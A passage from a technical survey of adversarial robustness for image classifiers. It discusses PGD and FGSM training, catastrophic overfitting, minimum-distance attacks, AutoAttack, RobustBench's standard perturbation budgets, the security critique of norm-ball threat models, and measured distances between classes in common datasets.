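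If the worst-case loss in this objective is low enough, no attack within the ball can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented. That holds only if PGD comes close to the real maximum, which nobody can check directly for a large network. For indirect evidence, Mądry and colleagues took five examples from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at many different peaks in the loss, about as far apart as random points in the ball, but the peaks had similar heights, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher peaks, so a model that withstands PGD should withstand all such "first-order" attacks. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist, but argued that gradient methods would have trouble finding them.

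Their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points. On MNIST, accuracy was 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% under 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts.

Mądry and colleagues said they chose the set of allowed changes to capture "perceptual similarity between images", and named better notions of similarity as an important research direction. They examined how well PGD maximises the loss inside the set, but didn't test whether every change in it leaves the image looking similar.

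### Why training on single steps fails

PGD training is slow because each attack step needs its own gradient computation. Seven-step training takes roughly seven times as long as ordinary training, so researchers kept trying to make FGSM training work, although it can fail in several related ways.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that networks trained on FGSM images could score higher on FGSM images than on clean ones, an effect they called "label leaking". FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, and its rule is so simple that a network can learn to infer the label from the result. The effect disappeared when they used an iterative attack, or a one-step attack that did not use the correct label. They therefore advised against testing robustness with FGSM in its original form. The adversarially trained MNIST network of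 2014 also leaked labels, but only on 79 of 10,000 test digits at a budget of 0.3.

Avoiding the leak did not make networks robust to stronger attacks. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on one-step images aimed at the least likely class. At a budget of 8 grey levels, it correctly classified 74.5% of such images but only 3.0% of those made with the iterative version of the same attack, hardly better than an ordinary network's 1.8%.

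One explanation is gradient masking, in which training changes the gradients around an example so that following them no longer leads to adversarial examples, even though these still exist within the perturbation budget. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cites work that found that masking was the main source of the apparent robustness from one-step training.

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) described the most abrupt failure and named it "catastrophic overfitting". A network in FGSM training gains some resistance to PGD, then loses nearly all of it within one epoch (a single pass through the data). Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded one such collapse on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so the FGSM figure alone would have hidden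 the failure.

"Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training" traces the collapse of robustness in single-step training to curvature in the loss. It measures this with gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the perturbation ball around it. Alignment equals 1 when the loss is linear across the ball and is near 0 when the two gradients are unrelated. During the collapse it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05. The same thing happened in a tiny network with four filters, one of which had turned into an edge detector that amplified noise. Switching off that filter raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

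After the collapse, the loss resembles the curve in the example above, peaking partway to the edge and dropping to a low value where FGSM lands. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a collapsed model tested with FGSM steps of different sizes. The model did well at 6/255 and badly at 2/255, although the smaller step should have been easier to withstand.

### Repairing FGSM training

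Wong and colleagues showed that a random start was enough to make FGSM training effective in their CIFAR-10 experiments at 8/255. Starting from the original image gave 0.00% accuracy under PGD, while starting from a random point in the ball gave 44.01%. Increasing the step to 10/255 and clipping afterwards raised this to 46.06%. Seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups reached 50.69%, but took 69 minutes, compared with 12 for FGSM. They argued that training examples need to span the whole ball, whereas plain FGSM moves pixels only to the limits of the budget.

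Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested that explanation by pushing each PGD perturbation to a corner of the box, so the model never trained on interior points. Robust accuracy stayed about the same, at 50.64% against 50.48%. They argued that a random start helps because it makes the average perturbation shorter, which keeps the straight-line approximation more accurate. Plain FGSM with its step cut to 7/255 did almost as well as FGSM with a random start (45.35% and 45.60%, both with training stopped before any collapse). These results are fairly strong evidence against the idea that variety alone matters.

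*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues instead that the random start helps a model recover after a collapse. In its experiments, plain FGSM training also produced a robust model if a few batches of PGD followed each collapse. The random start does not prevent collapse permanently. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that it delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it failed completely at budgets of 10/255 and above.

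Their own repair, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss when the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point differ in direction. It keeps the loss nearly linear, so that one step remains a good attack, but makes training about three times slower than plain FGSM. They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 without stopping early, attacking each model with 50 PGD steps from ten random starts:

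| Training method | Clean accuracy, 8/255 | PGD accuracy, 8/255 | Clean accuracy, 16/255 | PGD accuracy, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 82.15% | 48.43% | 68.65% | 9.92% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

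At 16/255, even two-step PGD training gave results that varied widely from run to run. Ten-step training was stable, but its clean accuracy was more than 21 points lower than at 8/255. These figures don't show how much of that drop comes from a harder task and how much from false labels inside the larger ball.

N-FGSM, a method from 2022, uses stronger noise. It moves each pixel by a random amount of up to twice the budget, takes an FGSM step of size ε, and leaves out the clipping. SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, also adds noise but adjusts the step to the curvature of the loss. It compares the slope along the attack direction before and after a step. If a step of size α leaves a fraction r of the original slope, and the loss is a quadratic curve, the peak is at

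$$\alpha^{*}=\frac{\alpha}{1-r}$$

In the example above, a step of 0.01 reduces the slope from 8 to 6, so r is 0.75 and the formula gives 0.04, exactly where the peak is. SORA needs little extra computation to get the second slope, because training already computes gradients at the attacked image. It uses an average of r over previous batches, replaces the numerator with a constant and caps the result at twice the budget. Each pixel value then moves by a random fraction of that step.

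On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Teymourian and colleagues measured 79.90% clean accuracy and 48.64% under ten-step PGD for SORA, against 79.05% and 48.73% for N-FGSM. Ten-step PGD is a weaker test than the one in the table, so these figures are not directly comparable with it. The two methods are practically tied on CIFAR-10, where SORA's step stayed at its cap for nearly all of training. But on PathMNIST, a set of colorectal tissue images, SORA kept 35.54% accuracy under a strong combined attack, while N-FGSM kept only 1.90%.

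Both methods train on images outside the ε-ball. A single pixel can move by up to three times the budget, or 24/255 when ε is 8/255, and the image keeps its original label. Teymourian and colleagues chose their budgets partly to avoid accidentally changing true labels, and reduced the budget to 3/255 for greyscale images of kidney cells. That precaution covers their test images better than their training images. Much of the extra movement is random noise, which is less likely to change what an image shows than a directed change of the same size, but keeping the original labels now requires assuming that the true class stays the same across a larger ball than the stated one.

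### Searching for the smallest change

Minimum-distance attacks look for the smallest change that fools a network, as Szegedy and colleagues did. DeepFool, which Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli, Alhussein Fawzi and Pascal Frossard published in 2016, does this without the slow L-BFGS search. According to *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), it approximates the class boundaries around the current image as flat surfaces and pushes the image towards the nearest one. Because the real boundaries curve, it repeats the calculation from each new position until the label changes.

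For a linear two-class model one calculation is exact. The L2 distance from x to the boundary is

$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_2}$$

The logistic regression in the previous section had 784 weights of ±0.02 and a starting score of 2. Its weight vector has length 0.56, so the nearest boundary point is 3.57 away in L2, and reaching it requires changing every pixel by about 0.13. A fixed-budget attack at 0.25 would show only that the model failed.

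Carlini and Wagner built a slower and more thorough attack. For a chosen wrong class t, their L2 version minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}z_i(x+\delta)-z_t(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\Big)$$

Here zᵢ is the model's raw score for class i, before it converts the scores to probabilities. With κ at zero, the second term disappears once class t has the highest score, and the attack then only shrinks the change. A larger κ requires a more confident mistake. As with L-BFGS, the attacker repeats the search with different values of c. Carlini and Wagner used their attacks against defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the probabilities produced by a first. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded every time.

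The search needs no budget because it returns a distance for each example. Researchers can then plot accuracy against distance, and readers can choose the cut-off they trust. Small changes are enough to fool an undefended network, so the true label is still easy to judge.

The attack still stops when the model's prediction differs from the original image's label, which is a mistake only if that label still applies to the new image. Carlini and Wagner's definition of an untargeted adversarial example compares the model's prediction for the new image with the correct label of the original. Against a perfect classifier, a minimum-distance attack would therefore return an image that belongs to another class or lies on the true class boundary. The reported distance would then measure how far the original image is from that boundary, not a flaw in the model. As a model improves, the attack has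 to change the image more, and it becomes more important for a person to check each result.

### Combining four attacks

A single attack can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with robustness, such as a badly chosen step size or vanishing gradients. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, reduces this risk by running four attacks with fixed settings. In its standard version they are:

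- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It shortens its step when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss based on the gaps between the model's raw scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this loss unchanged, so a model can't hide its gradients by being extremely confident.
- FAB, a minimum-distance attack. AutoAttack counts its result as a success if the distance is within the budget.
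- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error, so it can succeed where gradient masking defeats the other three.

AutoAttack counts an example as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it, so the combined score can't be higher than the score under any one of them. It is still only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used AutoAttack to check that their repaired models were not just masking gradients. At 8/255, accuracy fell from 47.58% under PGD to 44.54% under AutoAttack for the GradAlign model, and from 45.10% to 42.80% for the model trained with a random start. PGD had therefore missed some errors, but most of the measured robustness was real in the sense of the formula.

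All four attacks use the pixel values, the model's outputs and the original label, but no information about what a person would see. In the earlier two-pixel example, AutoAttack would record a failure on the first cat even for the classifier that matches the true boundary, because the dog region begins 0.10 away, within the budget of 0.15.

A more thorough search can make false labels matter more. If the perturbation ball contains a few points where the true class has changed, a weak attack may never reach them, while a strong attack on an accurate model can succeed at few other points. Mądry and colleagues saw a related case when they attacked their robust MNIST network with L2 perturbations of length 4.5. The network still classified many of the digits correctly, and they remarked that perturbations this large could confuse even a person.

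## How were the standard budgets chosen, and why are they kept?

The standard L-infinity budgets are 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Researchers mostly adopted these values from earlier papers. The clearest argument for any of them is the one about ink and blank paper in the 2014 FGSM paper, but Goodfellow and colleagues made it for an MNIST budget of 0.25, not 0.3.

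### Where the numbers came from

By 2016, Kurakin and colleagues had tested an MNIST network with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Mądry and colleagues made 0.3 the usual limit a year later by using it to train and attack their own network. They called these perturbations large, so they can't have chosen the limit to keep the changes invisible. Their laboratory then held a public contest to break the network, with the same limit for every entry.

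The ink argument gives no reason to prefer 0.3 to 0.25, because rounding restores a purely black-and-white digit after any change smaller than 0.5. With a budget of 0.25, an attacker can push any grey pixel between 0.25 and 0.75 across the halfway mark. With 0.3, that range widens to between 0.2 and 0.8, so the argument depends more heavily on real digits being close to black and white.

Sharma and Chen (2017) objected early to the contest's rule in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*. They ignored the limit and fooled the network with digits that had a high L-infinity distortion but looked almost unchanged. They concluded that L-infinity should not be the only measure of visible change. The rule had excluded some changes that people barely notice, while allowing an attacker to cover the whole background with a grey haze of 0.3.

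On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 grey levels. Kurakin and colleagues had judged changes of that size barely visible on ImageNet photographs, but that judgment may not hold for CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 pixels on a side and show some objects with a few dozen pixels. Mądry and colleagues justified their set of allowed changes by perceptual similarity, which doesn't single out 8 levels over 6 or 10.

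The other two values clearly come from earlier work. Croce and colleagues say this about RobustBench's budgets, but they don't name a paper. The oldest models on the ImageNet and L2 leaderboards date from 2019, so both values were probably in use by then.

The budgets are also hard to compare with one another. The ImageNet budget of 4/255 per value is half the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, but it allows a larger L2 distance because a typical ImageNet input has 150,528 values. Shifting every value by the full budget gives an L2 distance of about 6.1 on ImageNet and 1.74 on CIFAR-10. The L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, allows a change of only 2.3 grey levels per value, although an attacker could instead change a single value by 127 levels.

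### RobustBench and its current results

With RobustBench, Croce and colleagues turned common evaluation habits into fixed rules. It has leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet, each with a set budget, and its maintainers themselves run AutoAttack on the submitted models. They exclude three kinds of model that tend to defeat standard attacks without being more robust: those whose gradients are zero, those that make random choices, and those that solve an optimisation problem for each input. If another attack finds more errors than AutoAttack, the maintainers rank the model by the lower accuracy.

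The CIFAR-10 results under L-infinity come from RobustBench as it stood in April 2026. The rest come from a February 2026 copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

| Data and norm | Budget | Leading model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
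| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 4/255 | MIMIR Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |

A network by Mądry and colleagues is still 79th on the CIFAR-10 list, with a robust accuracy of 44.04%. Part of the current leader's advantage comes from training on 300 million synthetic images.

Some publications report higher records. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, names MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after training, as the leader on both CIFAR-10 (75.28%) and ImageNet (62.12%), but those scores are under AutoAttack alone. A stronger attack cut the CIFAR-10 score to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's score, and the documentation lists the ImageNet model at 58.92%.

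The leaderboard is also out of date. Bunzel found in July 2026 that its newest model dated from 2024. The ImageNet table has no entry for *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), which reports beating the previous L-infinity record by 11.4 percentage points with a very large network and web-scale data. The table above therefore shows only the best models on the leaderboard, and better ones exist, at least on ImageNet.

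### What a certificate proves

An attack that fails may simply have missed an error, whereas a certificate rules errors out. It is a proof that

$$f(x+\delta)=f(x)\quad\text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

For a linear model, the proof takes one line. In the logistic regression discussed earlier, the starting score is 2, and the worst possible change within a budget of 0.1 lowers it by 784 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 1.57, to 0.43. The score stays positive, so no image in the ball can change the model's answer. With a budget of 0.25, the score can fall below zero, so no certificate exists.

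One common method for deep networks passes the whole box through the network layer by layer, tracking the lowest and highest value each unit could take. If the predicted class's lowest possible score is still above every other class's highest possible score, the prediction is the same throughout the box. The method assumes that all units can reach their worst values at once, even if no single image makes them do so, so it can fail to certify a box that contains no error. According to Croce and colleagues, certified accuracy often falls well short of true robust accuracy, particularly for networks that were not trained with certification in mind.

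RobustBench lists one network built for certification. Its provable robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is 32.24%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two, which are 0.4 points apart. The tradeoff is a clean accuracy of only 44.73%. The top-ranked network has a robust accuracy of 73.71% but no such proof, so a better attack could still lower its score.

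Neither kind of proof uses information about what the images show. If the original prediction is right but the true class changes somewhere in the ball, the certificate guarantees a wrong prediction there. Tramèr and colleagues found this with a certified digit classifier whose predictions human labellers disagreed with. A larger certified radius is an improvement only until the ball includes images of another class.

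### The case for one fixed ball

The main argument for keeping the standard budgets is that fixed rules make results comparable, which the field needed. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count 18 proposed defences that three follow-up studies had shown to be weaker than first reported. This would have been harder to show clearly if each defence had used its own definition of a permitted change. Changing a budget now would also make new scores incomparable with old ones, and many of the 186 models that Bunzel took from the leaderboards would be tested at a perturbation size they were not trained for.

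Norm balls are also easy to compute with. Projecting onto an L-infinity ball only requires clipping the change to each pixel, and projecting onto an L2 ball only requires shrinking the whole change to the permitted length. A 20-step attack on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images does this 200,000 times, far too many for a person to check each time whether the image still belongs to its original class. Robustness certificates also depend on this simplicity, since it is easy to bound a layer's outputs when its inputs lie in a box.

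Gilmer and colleagues, who criticize the practice, point out that copying an image's label to its perturbed versions lets researchers test a model automatically on images that nobody has labelled, though only in a tiny part of the input space. They add that Goodfellow and colleagues had hoped the solution to this toy problem would carry over to harder ones.

Croce and colleagues make the more modest claim that robustness to small Lp changes is "necessary but not sufficient". On this view, the benchmark is a minimum test, because a model that mislabels a cat after an invisible change is not robust in any useful sense, even if it withstands other changes.

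Comparability and low computational requirements are reasons to use some fixed ball, but they apply equally to 4/255 and 8/255. The minimum-test argument supports a small ball in particular, because a test is necessary only if a perfect classifier would pass it. The argument therefore holds only for budgets at which the label-preservation assumption is true.

### The security critique

Many papers on these attacks open with a warning about security. Gilmer and colleagues asked whether any real attacker must follow the rules these papers use, where the attacker receives a random example and may change it only slightly. They found these rules in well over fifty papers, but could not find a convincing real case that required the change to be undetectable.

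They sorted attackers by what they are free to do:

- Some must keep the content of a given input but can alter it visibly. A pirate streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, and the viewers won't mind.
- Some can submit anything that doesn't arouse suspicion, such as a plausible disguise at a guarded entrance.
- Some need only deliver a certain kind of content. Spammers write their messages from scratch and have no original to stay close to.
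- Some face no limit on the input at all, such as a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone with face recognition.

Papers often motivate the standard rules with the example of a stop sign that an attacker subtly alters to confuse a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Signs also fall over without an attacker, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

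They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier because they lower clean accuracy. This loss has persisted; Bunzel compared robust models with ordinarily trained ones of the same architecture and found an average drop of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity and 8.5 on ImageNet.

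Gilmer and colleagues' most instructive experiment on budgets used the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its 0.3 ball. The attack changed only the background, meaning pixels more than two steps away from a bright one. Accuracy fell to 0%, although the digits were still readable. A simpler attack drew a straight line across the image at a random angle. It required no knowledge of the network and succeeded after a median of six attempts.

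Enlarging the ball would not fix this. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a ball big enough to include the background changes would also contain digits of other classes. Small movements raise the same problem, since shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible but is usually a large change in any Lp norm.

### The replies

Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with its section on test error and wrote a separate passage in reply. He argued that ordinary test sets are no more realistic than adversarial ones, because using them assumes that no attacker ever appears. In his view, security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeat and transfer to other models. The errors that FGSM finds occupy a vanishingly small part of the input space, but attackers can still exploit them. The right balance between clean and robust accuracy therefore depends on how often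 attacks occur.

If a defence lowers clean accuracy by L points and raises accuracy under attack by G points, it improves overall accuracy when the share of attacked inputs exceeds L/(L + G). RobustBench's ordinary comparison network scores 94.78% on clean images and 0% under attack. Compared with it, the listed network of Mądry and colleagues loses 7.64 points and gains 44.04, so it improves overall accuracy if more than about 15% of inputs are attacks. The current leader loses 1.10 points and gains 73.71, so its threshold is about 1.5%. These thresholds depend heavily on the baseline. Bunzel gives 99.5% as the best clean accuracy of any ordinary model on CIFAR-10, and if that model also scores zero under attack, the leader's threshold rises to about 7%.

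Goodfellow's reply answers the test set attack well, but it doesn't answer the larger objection. The robust model's calculated gain depends on attackers staying inside the ball, and Gilmer and colleagues' examples suggest that most would not.

Another reply is that work on norm balls has benefits outside security. Goodfellow defended it in a footnote as basic research that may help with security later, and RobustBench lists uses in transfer learning, interpretability, generalisation and robustness to other kinds of change. Gilmer and colleagues had written that solutions to the Lp problem don't seem to carry over to other threat models. Later evidence is mixed. On CIFAR-10 images with natural corruptions such as blur and fog, the tables on Ecosyste.ms give an accuracy of 73.46% for the ordinary network, 82.82% for one trained against L-infinity attacks and 88.23% for one trained against L2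 attacks. Some of that gain may come from larger networks and extra data. The best model listed, which came from research on compressing networks, reaches 92.78%. Training on norm balls seems to help with mild changes of other kinds, but there are better ways to get that benefit, and it did nothing against Gilmer and colleagues' background attack.

The security critique supports a larger budget, since realistic attackers make large changes, but copying the original label to the perturbed input is safest when the budget is small.

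### The budgets in recent research

Researchers still use the inherited values without much discussion. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, for example, adopts 8/255 as the most common choice for CIFAR. The paper studies the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, such a set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, whereas real photographs of one class vary in only about 20. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower-dimensional sets, though even the most robust networks had sets with far more than 20 dimensions. The paper uses the budget only to measure robust accuracy. If some perturbations within 8/255 do change an image's true class, the robust accuracies would be somewhat off, but the estimates of dimension would not change.

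Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, studied four ImageNet classifiers trained at 4/255. They used an image generator to search for pictures that two of the classifiers would confidently place in different classes, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched between 48.6% and 51.3% of the human choices. The average had to be close to 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers matches whichever label a person picks. The result for 17 other robust models, which were not used to make the pictures, is more informative. They matched individual people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people matched one another's 81.3% of the time. This shows that a model can rank well at 4/255 and still have different class boundaries from people. It doesn't test whether labels survive perturbations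 within that budget, because the pictures were not small changes to photographs.

The same methods now extend to models that have no fixed list of classes. CLIP turns images and captions into vectors, called embeddings, and compares them. Many vision-language models use an encoder of this type to process images. One way to make the encoder robust is to train it to give every image in a ball around the original nearly the same embedding as the original. This assumes more than label preservation does, because the embeddings have to work with any caption. A change to a photograph might leave a street recognisable but blur the number on a distant house, so that "a street" is still a true description but "a house numbered 38" is not.

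The problem is harder for language models. They convert each word or word fragment into a vector called an embedding, and researchers can use PGD to find a bounded change to these vectors, much as they would for pixels. If the original text is a request that the model should refuse, training treats "refuse" as the correct response to every point in the ball. Label preservation would then mean that every point still expresses a request the model should refuse.

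Part of this assumption is easier to check for text than for images because a model's vocabulary is finite, so a researcher can measure the distance from each word's embedding to its nearest neighbour. If the budget for each word is smaller than that distance, the ball of allowed perturbations contains no other text of the same length, and the attack cannot have turned one real sentence into another. But nearly all the points in the ball correspond to no text, so researchers cannot use the usual test of showing the altered input to human labellers. They could have the model paraphrase the altered embedding and ask people to judge the paraphrase, but this would use the output of the model under attack to determine what the input means.

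## Are images of different classes farther apart than the budgets?

A check much like the one for word embeddings measures how far each image is from the nearest image with a different label. Yang and colleagues did this for four datasets. After they set aside a few faulty examples, images with different labels were always more than twice the budget apart, which is the strongest measured support for the usual budgets.

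### The measured distances

For every training and test image, Yang and colleagues used an exact search to find the closest training image with a different label, measuring distance in the L-infinity norm. They did this for MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house-number digits), and Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes, with images they shrank to 64 × 64 pixels).

| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from test to training images | Half the smaller distance | Budget in the study |
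|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 (27/255) | 0.031 (8/255) |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 (12/255) | 0.031 (8/255) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 (23/255) | 0.005 |

Half the distance between two images matters because balls of the same size around them can meet only if the images are no more than two budgets apart. The closest differently labelled images in CIFAR-10 differ by 54 grey levels. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) obtained the same figure for the training and test sets combined in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*. Balls around differently labelled images therefore stay apart up to a budget of about 27/255, more than three times the standard budget.

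The margin on MNIST is smaller than the table suggests, because Yang and colleagues compared the distances with a budget of 0.1 rather than the common 0.3. Images with different labels are at least 0.737 apart, which is still more than twice 0.3. But it is less than twice 0.4, so at a budget of 0.4 at least two balls with different labels overlap, and no classifier can give both labels to a point they share.

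### Why separation allows a robust classifier

Yang and colleagues also proved that if classes are r-separated, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust at radius r. Their proof constructs a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest member of any class.

Suppose x belongs to class y. Its distance to its own class is zero, and its distance to any other class j is at least 2r. An attacker now adds a change δ no larger than r. By the triangle inequality, moving a point by some amount can't change its distance to any class by more than that amount, so

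$$d_y(x+\delta)\;\le\; r\;\le\; d_j(x+\delta)$$

Class y is still the nearest, so the classifier still outputs y. Two classes can tie if both distances equal r exactly, but a slightly smaller budget prevents this. With the CIFAR-10 figures and a budget of 8/255, an attacked image is at most 8 grey levels from its own class and at least 46 from every other class.

Yang and colleagues trained some networks with access to the test images to check that ordinary networks could represent such a classifier. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the resulting network kept 99.99% accuracy under attack. Networks trained without the test images reached 52.32% at best. The researchers concluded that the usual loss of accuracy in robust training comes from the training methods, not the data.

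Training and scoring both used the original label throughout each ball. The 99.99% score therefore shows that the copied labels don't conflict, so a network can learn them all, but it doesn't show that they are true.

### From recorded images to whole classes

The theorem requires a gap between entire classes, but the measurements cover only recorded images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that any closer images must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets, so a classifier could still do well on those sets. This reasonably answers their question of whether a classifier can be both accurate and robust on a benchmark. It doesn't show that small perturbations preserve the true class, because an attacker can construct images that a camera would almost never record.

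Adding images to a dataset can only lower the smallest distance between classes or leave it unchanged, so the measured distance is an upper limit on the true one. The point halfway between the two closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes is 27 grey levels from each. It can't have both labels, so at least one of the images loses its true label within 27/255. A budget of 27/255 or more therefore can't preserve every label, but the measurements can't show that any smaller budget does.

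Sampled images can be far apart even when there is almost no gap between their classes. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) considers images spread evenly over all possible pixel values, with ten equally common classes. Whatever shape the classes have, at least 94% of these images lie within an L2 distance of 0.5 of another class. But if each image has 3,072 values, two random images are typically √(3,072/6), or about 22.6, apart, and by a rough estimate the closest pair among 50,000 would still be about 21 apart. Budgets of up to about 10 would therefore pass an r-separation test, although 10 is twenty times the distance within which nearly every image can change class. Real photographs are not spread evenly, so this case doesn't show what budget is right for CIFAR-10.

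Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, base an explicit assumption on the measured separation between classes. To estimate how often a classifier will fail, they divide the input space into cells smaller than r, which is half that separation, and assume that each cell has a single true label. This is reasonable in their main example, where each input consists of two numbers and 62,500 cells cover every possibility. Dividing the CIFAR-10 input space into cells 27/255 wide would produce a number of cells with about 3,000 digits, and the dataset has only 60,000 images to check them with. Zhao and colleagues also overstate the margin by describing r as three to seven times the usual budget, when those multiples refer to the full separation, 2r. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, r is between 1.5 and 3.7 times the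 budget that Yang and colleagues used.

Siedel and colleagues tested whether networks behave differently once noise exceeds the separation radius, which is 27/255 for CIFAR-10. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with random noise and tested them at several noise levels. A network trained with noise of up to 27/255 classified 88.2% of images correctly at that level and 86.1% at about 38/255. Accuracy fell only gradually beyond the radius. This is weak evidence about labels, because random noise almost never lands where two balls overlap. It does suggest that the separation radius has no special importance for a trained network, and Siedel and colleagues found it of little use for choosing how much noise to train with.

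### Distances within a class

Nearly all photographs are far apart in L-infinity distance. Even two photographs of the same cat usually differ a lot in at least one of their 3,072 values. In *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) found images of the same class that were 1.0 apart, the largest distance possible, in all five datasets they measured.

That compares the farthest images within a class with the closest images across classes, which makes the classes look less separated than they are. A fairer test is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each test image with the class of the closest training image. It is accurate only if images tend to be closer to their own class than to others. Park and colleagues measured its accuracy on several datasets, including STL-10, which has ten classes of larger photographs.

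| Dataset | Accuracy with L-infinity distance | Accuracy with L2 distance | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.92% | 96.92% | about 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.23% | 35.46% | 10% |
| STL-10 | 11.34% | 28.01% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.53% | 17.56% | 1% |

For more than four in five CIFAR-10 test images, the closest training image in L-infinity belongs to another class. In STL-10, images with different labels are at least 0.345 apart, a larger minimum distance than in CIFAR-10, but the nearest neighbour is hardly a better guide to the class than a guess. These figures come from the paper's appendix; its main text prints the L-infinity error rates under the heading "accuracy".

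These results also show how much the theorem depends on knowing the whole of each class. If each class is represented only by its recorded images, the classifier in the proof becomes the nearest-neighbour rule. On the CIFAR-10 training images, that rule is perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than 27/255, but it classifies only 18% of new images correctly.

Park and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that a conflict between robustness and accuracy is inherent in pixel space. They prove that the nearest-neighbour rule works when classes are compact and well separated, but this doesn't mean that every other classifier must fail when they aren't. Their results do show that pixel distance is a poor guide to what a photograph depicts. When they measured L-infinity distances between a trained network's internal features rather than between pixels, the nearest-neighbour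 rule reached 92.54% on CIFAR-10.

In the appendix of their paper, Yang and colleagues gave the images random labels and measured the distances again. The smallest distance between differently labelled training images fell from 0.737 to 0.231 on MNIST and from 0.212 to 0.125 on CIFAR-10, but the new distances were still more than twice the budgets in the study. The two training sets therefore pass the separation test even with meaningless labels, and some classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust on them. This means that passing the test can't be evidence that the labels describe what the altered images show.

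Yang and colleagues ran this experiment to show that images of the same class are closer together than images of different classes. On MNIST they are, to some extent. Random labels reduced the average distance from a training digit to its nearest differently labelled neighbour from 0.990 to 0.902. At the common budget of 0.3, the digits pass the test with their real labels but would fail it with random ones. On CIFAR-10 the average barely moved, from 0.479 to 0.476, so the separation between photographs hardly reflects their classes.

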